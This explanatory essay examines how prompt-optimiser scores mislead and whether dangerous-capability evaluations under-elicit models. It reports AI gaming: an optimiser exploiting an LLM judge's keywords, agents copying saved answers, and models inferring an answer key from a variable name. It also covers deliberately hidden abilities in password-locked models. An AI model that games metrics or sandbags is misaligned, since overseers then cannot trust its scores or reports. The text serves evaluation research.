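| GSM8K (school maths) | 6.2 | −0.9 |

With 256 validation questions, the two gains differed by at most 3 points. But the larger set did not improve GEPA's prompts, even when Hu and Tang extended the search to 2,250 runs. Each candidate had to be scored on 16 times as many questions, so GEPA could try far fewer candidates. The larger set did help MIPROv2, which chooses from a list of instructions written in advance. Its real gain on TREC was 11.4 points with 256 validation questions and 5.8 with 16.

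Validation scores were especially misleading when the starting prompt was already good. When GEPA was restarted from its own best prompts with 16 validation questions, its validation scores rose by 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77.

The bias can be much smaller. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro. They report that the winning prompt's score was too high by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average. However, they compared it with a weighted average of the scores of all the shortlisted prompts, in which a prompt that scores 40% counts only about 10% more than one that scores 30%. Much of the gap is probably a real advantage, since the best prompt should beat an average one.

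Another result from Zhang and colleagues gives a better estimate of the overstatement. When they picked the best prompt using some of the questions and scored it on the others, its score was only 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than when they used the same questions for both. An error of that size matters mainly when two prompts have similar scores.

### What if an optimiser only proposes and selects?

Trying several prompts and keeping the best can also produce real gains. Chen's write-and-test method, the simple control, improved results this way and tied with GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini. It used an average of 1,761 program runs per task, compared with 3,936 for GEPA, and cost an average of $7.70, compared with GEPA's $11.34.

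The table shows test scores in per cent.

| Task | Original prompt | GEPA | Write and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 36.1 | 65.0 | 59.0 |
| HoVer | 40.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 |
| PUPA (privacy) | 80.8 | 90.1 | 94.1 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 48.1 | 49.8 | 51.5 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 40.0 | 48.0 | 48.0 |
| LiveBench-Math | 55.8 | 64.2 | 59.5 |
| Average | 50.2 | 61.1 | 61.1 |

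GEPA was ahead on HotPotQA and LiveBench-Math, two of the tasks that need the most reasoning. More search closed most of the gap on HotPotQA, where the control reached 63.7% with six times as many runs. But the extra runs didn't help Qwen3 8B, so reading the traces may give GEPA an advantage there. Chen didn't test GEPA's components separately, so this is only a guess.

The exact tie partly results from how much search each task happened to get. On HoVer, the control scored 45.7% after a search of 620 runs, and Chen replaced that result with one from a search of 7,068. With the original result, the control's average would have been 59.6%. On the other hand, the table leaves out the longer HotPotQA search, which would have raised the average by 0.8 points. It is still fair to describe the control as about as good as GEPA.

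Chen also tested StablePrompt, an optimiser that uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the prompts. Removing that training changed average text classification scores by no more than half a point and cut the cost to about a third. On MMLU and two sets of more open-ended tasks, the training raised scores by between 1.8 and 4.4 points. On one of those sets, a longer search without training closed the gap.

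### Is a gap of 45 points the winner's curse?

The control's IFBench prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini scored 96.7% on the validation questions and 51.5% on the test. Selecting the best-scoring prompt can't explain most of this 45-point gap, although Chen describes such gaps as a winner's-curse effect. The search budget implies about 30 validation questions and 20 candidate prompts. If all 20 prompts were truly 51.5% accurate and their errors were independent, the best would score about 69% on validation, which accounts for only 17 points of the gap.

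The validation and test questions also came from different sources. Agrawal and colleagues, whose set-up Chen followed, took the validation questions from a collection made for training models and the test questions from IFBench. IFBench has 58 kinds of deliberately unfamiliar constraint, such as writing two statements for every question. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), which introduced IFBench, reports that models do far worse on these than on the familiar constraints of an older test. One 8-billion-parameter model scored 82.4% on the older test and 28.9% on IFBench, without any prompt search.

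A developer can check whether the validation questions are easier by scoring the original prompt on both sets. If that prompt also scores 30 or 40 points higher on the validation questions, they are easier. Comparing the gain on each set, instead of the final scores, largely cancels out the difference in difficulty.

The AIME result is harder to interpret. The same model scored 80.0% on validation questions from the 2022 to 2024 competitions and 48.0% on the 2025 test. Choosing the best of 20 candidates on about 15 validation questions could account for as much as 24 points of the 32-point gap. The rest could be because the 2025 problems were harder, or because the model had seen the older ones in training.

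LiveBench-Math is a cleaner case because Agrawal and colleagues shuffled one set of 368 questions and divided it equally into training, validation and test sets. When Chen extended the search from 620 to 1,860 runs, validation accuracy rose and test accuracy fell, leaving gaps of 21.0 and 13.5 points between the two. If the validation set still had 30 questions, the longer search tried about 60 candidates, and luck alone could produce a gap of about 21 points.

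Luck explains the higher validation scores better than it explains the lower test scores. Trying more independent random proposals shouldn't normally make the chosen prompt worse on average. Each result comes from one search and about 120 test questions, so the drop in test scores could be chance. On HoVer, the gaps were at most 3.3 points even after more than 7,000 runs, perhaps because the candidates mostly succeeded and failed on the same questions.

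### What can one extra right answer hide?

Two prompts can score almost the same while getting different questions right. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) had GPT-5 rewrite prompts over up to three rounds and recorded which answers changed. In one task, which had 49 test questions, the model had to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US evidence law.

| Model | Right before | Right after | Fixed | Broken | Total changed |
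|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 35 | 36 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 35 | 34 | 8 | 9 | 17 |

The score changed by only one question each time, but 27% to 35% of the results changed, so cases that used to work for existing users may now fail. On PUPA, by contrast, the new prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini fixed ten answers and broke none.

Some answers change when the same prompt is run again. When Mitra and Mahmud ran an unchanged prompt twice on 42 IFBench questions, one result changed. Another prompt, run twice on 30 AIME problems, produced four correct answers the first time and three the second. If the hearsay task is similar, variation between runs would explain only a few of the 13 to 17 changes.

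The number of changed answers also shows how uncertain a small gain is. If each of 13 changes were equally likely to be a fix or a break, the net change would have a standard error of √13 ≈ 3.6 questions, or about 7 points on this test. A gain of one question is therefore no evidence that the new prompt is better. Yet the same prompt had raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on the 25 validation questions from 76% to 96%.

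Across the 17 searches that returned a new prompt, the average gain was 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions, about a third less. This drop can't be attributed to the winner's curse alone, because GPT-5 also saw the validation questions as feedback and could have tailored the prompts to them.

### When is a few-shot result not few-shot?

A score can also understate how much data a system needs. If a developer used 1,000 other labelled examples to choose a five-shot prompt, the method needed 1,005 labels.

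Perez, Kiela and Cho call this tuned few-shot learning in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021). In true few-shot learning, the developer has only the few examples and must also use them to choose the prompt. Perez and colleagues tested how well prompts can be chosen this way on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born. They used nine models from the GPT family, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind of fact and only five labelled examples.

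One way to choose a prompt was cross-validation, which hides one of the five examples, uses the other four as demonstrations, checks the model's prediction for the hidden one, and repeats this for all five. The prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompts, which Perez and colleagues identified using many held-out labels. That gap is probably somewhat too large, because they appear to have picked the best prompts by their test scores, which would also inflate those scores through the winner's curse.

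Using five examples to choose a prompt was unreliable. It did slightly better than random choice on average, but had a 27% chance of picking a prompt that scored about 13 points below the average prompt. Neither using up to 40 examples nor using more computation consistently improved the results.

A DSPy prompt with four bootstrapped demonstrations can take hundreds of labelled examples to build, so its score is not a four-shot result. Khattab and colleagues, for example, used 500 labelled GSM8K questions to make and choose their demonstrations. Their scores are still valid, and 500 labels may be cheap to collect, but the natural comparison is with other ways to use 500 labels, including fine-tuning, rather than with a prompt that somebody wrote from four examples.

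### When the test leaks or the metric fails

A test set gives a fair score only if the optimiser has not used it. Mitra and Mahmud report that, with an earlier version of their optimiser, accuracy on 64 hearsay questions rose from 68.8% to 73.4% when GPT-5 didn't see the test questions, and to 95.3% when it received them as feedback.

Leaks are often less direct. A developer might read the test errors, edit the prompt by hand and run the test again. Or they might test five prompts and report the best, which turns the test set into another validation set. Each StablePrompt score in Chen's audit is the best test score among five prompts. Chen selected scores this way both with and without reinforcement learning, so the comparison is still informative, but the scores are too high. A starting prompt can also cause a leak if somebody tuned it on the same benchmark for an earlier paper.

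Even a secret test set won't help if the metric rewards the wrong thing. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a language model judged whether a system's explanations matched the expected ones. The judge gave too much weight to certain keywords, and the optimiser found a prompt that made the system begin every explanation with a standard paragraph full of them. Scores rose although the added text was meaningless. The prompt would work just as well on new questions marked by the same judge.

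The judge was also less reliable than it had seemed. Its developers tuned it on 15 cases until it agreed with human labels 80% of the time, but on the full set of 54 it agreed only 51.9% of the time. In some early runs, the agents could also read saved outputs from previous evaluations and copy an answer instead of working it out.

### Which safeguard fixes which problem?

| Problem | Safeguard |
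|---|---|
| The winning score includes luck | Score the chosen prompt on fresh questions |
| The search picked a poor prompt | Use more validation questions, and test the original prompt too |
| Validation questions are easier than test questions | Compare gains over the original prompt on each set |
| New failures cancel out the improvements | Count fixed and broken answers |
| "Few-shot" hides the use of many labels | Count every label used to make or choose the prompt |
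| The optimiser or developer saw the test | Keep the test questions out of reach, run the test once, and search the prompt for copied text |
| The prompt exploits the metric | Have people read some outputs, and score them with a metric the optimiser never used |
| An agent can find the answers | Remove its access to saved outputs and answer files |

A fresh test needs enough questions to detect the gain. If two prompts get different results on 20% of questions, the measured difference between them has a standard error of about √(0.2/n), which is 5.6 points with 64 questions and 2.0 with 500. Hu and Tang found almost the same error in practice. When they scored the first and latest prompts on 64 fresh questions, the average bias disappeared, but a single estimate was still typically off by 5.7 points. A test of that size can expose a false gain of 25 points but can't confirm a real gain of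 3.

When labelled examples are scarce, the developer can split them repeatedly, each time choosing a prompt on one part and scoring it on the other. The average score shows how well the method of choosing prompts works, although different splits may lead to different prompts.

Stricter rules for accepting new prompts didn't help in Hu and Tang's experiments. With 16 validation questions, requiring a statistically significant improvement before each change reduced two models' real gains on TREC by 7.4 and 12.3 points. The rule rejected lucky prompts, but it also rejected many good ones, because 16 questions are too few to distinguish the two.

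## Do safety evaluations understate what models can do, and would optimisers help?

In a test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, underrating a model is worse than overrating it, because developers treat a low score as a reason to leave out safeguards. A company choosing between two models loses about as much from either error.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind uses this reasoning. The developer picks tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity, sets a threshold and tests the model. If the score is below the threshold, the developer can make an inability safety case, which argues that the model can't cause that kind of harm and so needs no extra protection. If the score was low only because the prompt was bad, the developer releases a dangerous model without protection.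 A score that is too high causes problems too, such as safeguards that get in the way of legitimate biologists, but the developer can loosen those later.

### Refusals and a score of zero

Elicitation means trying to get a model to perform as well as it can, and under-elicitation means measuring less than its best performance. Refusals are an obvious cause, because a model that declines to answer a question about viruses scores the same as one that doesn't know the answer.

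OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two scores for each of four biology tests. The second score counts refusals as successes. All figures are percentages, and the thresholds are based on how human experts performed.

| Test | Score | Refusals counted as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8 | 63.1 | 31 |
| Fixing published lab protocols | 41.4 | 45.4 | 54 |
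| Practical know-how for biological threats | 63.3 | 90.0 | 80 |
| Fixing unpublished lab protocols | 48.4 | 63.5 | 36.4 |

On the third test, the adjustment raises the model's score from well below the threshold to above it. The two scores correspond to 38 and 54 successes out of 60 questions. The higher score is an upper bound, since the model would probably have got some of the 16 questions that make up the difference wrong. Leaving those out gives 38 out of 44, or 86%, which is still above the threshold. OpenAI applied its strictest biology safeguards short of the "Critical" level anyway, and thinks this test may have become too easy to be useful.

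For its more advanced biology tests, OpenAI also ran a "helpful-only" version of the model, which had been trained much less to refuse requests. This version did slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting which coronaviruses enter which animals' cells (0.45 against 0.42) and slightly worse at predicting the effects of mutations on a human protein (0.35 against 0.40). So refusals don't seem to explain the scores on those tests.

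One result does look like a possible elicitation failure. Models were given five candidate proteins, only one of which binds to the target. Picking one at random would score 20% on average, but Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, scored 7.6%. OpenAI had not told the models how many of the five were correct, so they may have named several or none. Whatever the reason, a score far below chance is weak evidence of how well a model understands proteins. OpenAI has since retired the test, mainly because some earlier versions of Astra had worked out that only one was correct from a variable name that included "single_true".

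### How hard should an evaluator try?

Under Shah and colleagues' definition of elicitation, the evaluator should find the score that the model could reach with an amount of enhancement "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". Enhancement includes prompting, fine-tuning and letting the model compute for longer.

They give three reasons for testing more than the model as released. Someone who steals the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Even without the weights, someone may find a better technique after the release, when it is too late to add safeguards. A developer could also have altered a model to fail the test while keeping the ability, and active elicitation makes that harder to hide.

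Shah and colleagues acknowledge that there will always be some way to improve a score further, and they leave open how much effort is appropriate under the definition. An evaluator could put in more effort than any likely attacker would, but Shah and colleagues consider this too conservative and a poor use of safety researchers' time.

The answer also depends on the attacker. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, malicious users differ in their skill with models, their knowledge of the subject and the computing power they can afford. A biologist who has never written a prompt and a skilled programmer who knows no biology would get different results from the same model, so a single score can't describe what both could do with it.

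### What do the rules require, and what do laboratories report?

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) applies the same idea to developers of the most capable general-purpose models who sign it. They must use "at least state-of-the-art" techniques that minimise under-elicitation and at least match the skills of the misusers they are worried about. Their test set-up must also match the model's expected use, including its tools. The Code lists prompt engineering and fine-tuning as possible methods, but not automatic prompt optimisation.

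Under the Code of Practice, an evaluation team should also generally have at least 20 business days, enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers who check whether bugs or refusals have lowered the scores. Signing the code is optional, because developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the start date for enforcing the underlying rules.

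METR (2024), an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, has published more detailed guidelines. Evaluators improve the prompts, tools and training on one set of tasks, the development set, and then score the model on another. They sort the remaining failures by how easy they would be to fix:

- A spurious failure has a simple fix that works for nearly all tasks. For example, the agent submits its answer unchecked although it has plenty of its budget left.
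- A real failure has no obvious fix, such as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- A trade-off has a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, but one that checks less will make more mistakes.

Evaluators should fix spurious failures even when they first appear in the final test, or count those runs as successes. An attacker would fix them too, so this is reasonable in a safety evaluation, though it would be cheating in a product comparison. Real failures count as failures if an honest attempt to fix them on the development set didn't work.

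The evaluators then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR suggests checking this afterwards by having another team try to improve it. METR describes its guidelines as informed guesses, and had not yet used them in a full evaluation when it published them.

Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers had reported about their models by November 2025. Three described elicitation:

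- For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported tools, longer reasoning, helpful-only versions, and prompts revised after studying failures.
- For GPT-5, OpenAI reported tools and up to 12 attempts per problem in cybersecurity tests, and repeated attempts in tests of AI self-improvement. It also reported custom training and prompting, but did not specify which tests used them.
- For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind reported tools, prompt engineering and 10 to 50 attempts per problem. On machine-learning research tasks it compared 43 runs of 45 minutes with 16 runs of two hours, which are two ways to spend about 32 hours.

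The table has "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, although they may have done work that they didn't publish.

None of the entries lists automatic prompt optimisation. Anthropic revised prompts after studying failures, which is close to what GEPA does, but nothing in the table suggests that a program did the revising. OpenAI's 2026 system card says its general approach is to try several methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant", but doesn't specify who or what wrote the prompts. (Scaffolding is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and sequence of steps.) A laboratory could use an optimiser and report it simply as prompting, so these documents don't show how common the practice is.

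OpenAI put far more effort into its hardest cybersecurity tests than a prompt search usually involves. Astra worked with up to 64 subagents (helper copies of the model) and had access to the source code and the web. It broke into a test build of a web browser after 29 hours and adapted the attack to the official release in another 12. The supervising experts were not allowed to give it ideas. That is the right rule for measuring what Astra can do alone, but an attacker with the same expertise would help it, so the result may understate what Astra and the attacker could do together.

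### How large is the gap?

Shah and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Davidson and colleagues as evidence that new techniques can greatly improve models that are already trained. The AI Security Institute estimates that elicitation, through good tools and prompts, can improve a model's performance as much as training it with five to twenty times more compute.

Underestimating a model's capabilities can erode the safety margin developers leave between tests. Some developers repeat their dangerous-capability tests after a set increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with improvements in training methods. Suppose a developer tests after every fourfold increase and sets its threshold to leave a fourfold margin before the model becomes dangerous. If its evaluators missed a technique worth a fivefold increase, the model could already be dangerous when it passes the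 test.

Much larger gains are possible on single tests. Shah and colleagues mention a 2024 project by Glazunov and Brand that used tools, chain of thought and other techniques to improve scores on a cybersecurity benchmark, CyberSecEval 2, by up to 20 times. Because scores can't exceed 100%, a 20-fold gain requires a starting score of 5% or less. An evaluator who saw only that first score might reasonably have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

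These figures reflect the combined effect of prompting, tools, extra computation and sometimes training. For recent models, the wording of the prompt seems to account for only a small part of the total. In the HELM tests by Aali and colleagues, optimised prompts scored a tenth of a point higher than plain chain-of-thought prompts. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a set-up that used its developer's memory features. An evaluator with a limited budget should probably check tools and memory first.

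### Hiding an ability on purpose

Under-elicitation is difficult to measure because nobody knows a model's true ability. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by hiding a known ability behind a password and then trying to recover it without the password.

Researchers trained a capable model to give good answers when a prompt contained a certain password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. Without the password, a model with 7 billion parameters learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned this model on a few good answers, without the password, and compared the resulting score with the score the model got when given the password.

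On tasks with long answers, such as programming and mathematics, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Training on one kind of problem also recovered performance on other kinds, in some cases even when it was hidden behind a different password. When no good demonstrations were available but the researchers could still score the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, if the model's initial attempts weren't too poor.

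One exception was the multiple-choice exam MMLU, which took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. On a task that involved explaining mistakes in code, fine-tuning on reference answers never reached the unlocked score. Demonstrations from a weaker model also left some of the ability hidden, however many the researchers used. This is a problem for testing future models, because people can't write good demonstrations of a task that the model does better than they do.

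All of this was done by fine-tuning, and a bootstrapped demonstration in a prompt might not have the same effect. For MMLU, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model to do badly even when the prompt included a correctly answered question, so adding another such demonstration would probably not have unlocked it.

The locks were also artificial, and most of the models were small. A model that hides an ability for reasons of its own might be easier or harder to unlock. Still, the experiment gives evaluators a good reason to include fine-tuning whenever they have access to it, rather than rely on prompts alone.

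### Would an optimiser find what evaluators miss?

#### The case for using one

The simplest argument for using optimisers in safety evaluations is that a basic DSPy run costs about two dollars, which almost any attacker can afford. If evaluators are supposed to match an attacker's effort, they should at least try what a hobbyist could do in an afternoon.

An optimiser's search is also easier to describe than a person's work on prompts. A report that two experts spent a week on the prompts doesn't show how skilled they were or what they tried. An evaluator who uses an optimiser can publish its version, its settings and the number of program runs, and repeat the same search on next year's model. This would help show whether a higher score came from a more capable model or from more effort by the evaluator. The EU Code treats the secure release of elicitation techniques to regulators as one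 way to show that results are reproducible, and an optimiser's log would suit that purpose. Some logs would have to stay confidential, since a prompt that makes a model better at attacking computers would also help attackers.

Optimisers are particularly suited to fixing some of the failures METR calls spurious. METR's examples include agents that wait for a human to confirm each step, don't understand their tools, or do half the task and suggest that somebody else finish it. METR defines one group of spurious failures as mistakes the evaluator could fix by adding the same text to every prompt. GEPA uses failed runs to write this kind of text. It wouldn't help with other spurious failures, such as software that cuts off part of the task description, and somebody still has to look for those.

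#### The case against

Bootstrapping needs some successful runs, but dangerous-capability tests are often small and hard. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges in which the model must find and exploit security flaws, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. If an evaluator split the challenges into three roughly equal sets, the solved challenge would have about a one in three chance of being in the training set. Otherwise the optimiser would have no successful run to learn from. GEPA can learn from failures, but it needs a score that rises when the model makes progress.

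METR's solution is to develop prompts on different but similar tasks. This protects the test set, but someone has to build the extra tasks, and building good ones requires expertise. A few examples are also not enough to choose between prompts of similar quality.

Long tasks also make each run expensive. A medium GEPA search on a task with 100 validation examples takes about 1,700 program runs. At one cent per run, the search costs $17. If each run instead involves an agent working for 12 hours and costs $50, the search costs $85,000. To finish within the Code's 20 business days, the evaluator would need about 30 agents running at once, day and night. A well-funded laboratory could do this, but it might be better to spend the money on longer runs or better tools.

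The gain from optimisers may also be small. In the chess tests by Lesort and colleagues, no optimiser improved on GPT-5.6 Luna's original prompt, and bootstrapped demonstrations lowered its score substantially. An evaluator who replaced the original prompt without checking that the new one scored higher could therefore understate the model's abilities even more.

A prompt search that uses little compute seems worth adding for tests with many short questions, such as multiple-choice biology exams. For agents that work for hours, it is probably better to have people read the failed runs, fix the obvious problems and improve the tools, perhaps with a small automated search on shorter versions of the tasks.

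### Why a failed search doesn't prove a ceiling

Let A(p) be the model's true success rate with prompt p, and let C be its highest success rate with any reasonable prompt. (A prompt that contains the answers doesn't count, for the reasons discussed in the section on revealed and supplied abilities.) For every reasonable prompt,

A(p) ≤ C

so each prompt that works gives a lower bound on C. Suppose the danger threshold is 50%, and a chosen prompt succeeds on 62 of 100 fresh tasks. Allowing for luck, its true success rate is very likely at least 54%. C must be at least as high as that, so the model has crossed the threshold. It doesn't matter how the evaluator found the prompt, or whether a better one exists.

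Suppose the best prompt succeeds on only 40 of 100 tasks. Its true success rate is very likely below 48%, but this limit doesn't apply to C, because the margin of error accounts for luck in the choice of tasks and not for prompts that nobody tried. OpenAI therefore describes its capability results as a lower bound, and notes that further prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolding could bring out more.

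A failed search is some evidence that successful prompts are rare. If 5% of the prompts that an optimiser might write would push the score over the threshold, 59 independent tries would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If all 59 fail, the share is probably below 5%. But this estimate applies only to the kind of prompt that the optimiser writes. In the chess tests, the prompt that worked best for DeepSeek V4 Pro came from a search on a different model.

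A password-locked model is an extreme case. If its password were eight random lowercase letters, there would be about 209 billion possibilities. A prompt with seven correct letters would score no better than one with none, so an optimiser would have nothing to guide its search. It would find no prompt that helps, although the password would reveal the model's full ability.

A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker who can try again. If a model fails all 22 tasks in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 13%, which would give it a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts at a task. Tests of hacking should allow extra attempts, even though these can make a product comparison unfair, because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt has worked. OpenAI gives full credit on one of its hacking tests if any of five attempts takes control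 of the program. Someone trying to make a pathogen can't check ten answers as easily, so a single attempt may be a more realistic measure of that risk.

Evaluators can judge how much evidence a failed search provides by running the same search on a model whose hidden ability they already know. METR suggests using password-locked models for this. If the search recovers most of that ability, its failure on a new model is moderately reassuring, at least about abilities hidden in a similar way, but if it recovers nothing, its failure provides hardly any evidence.
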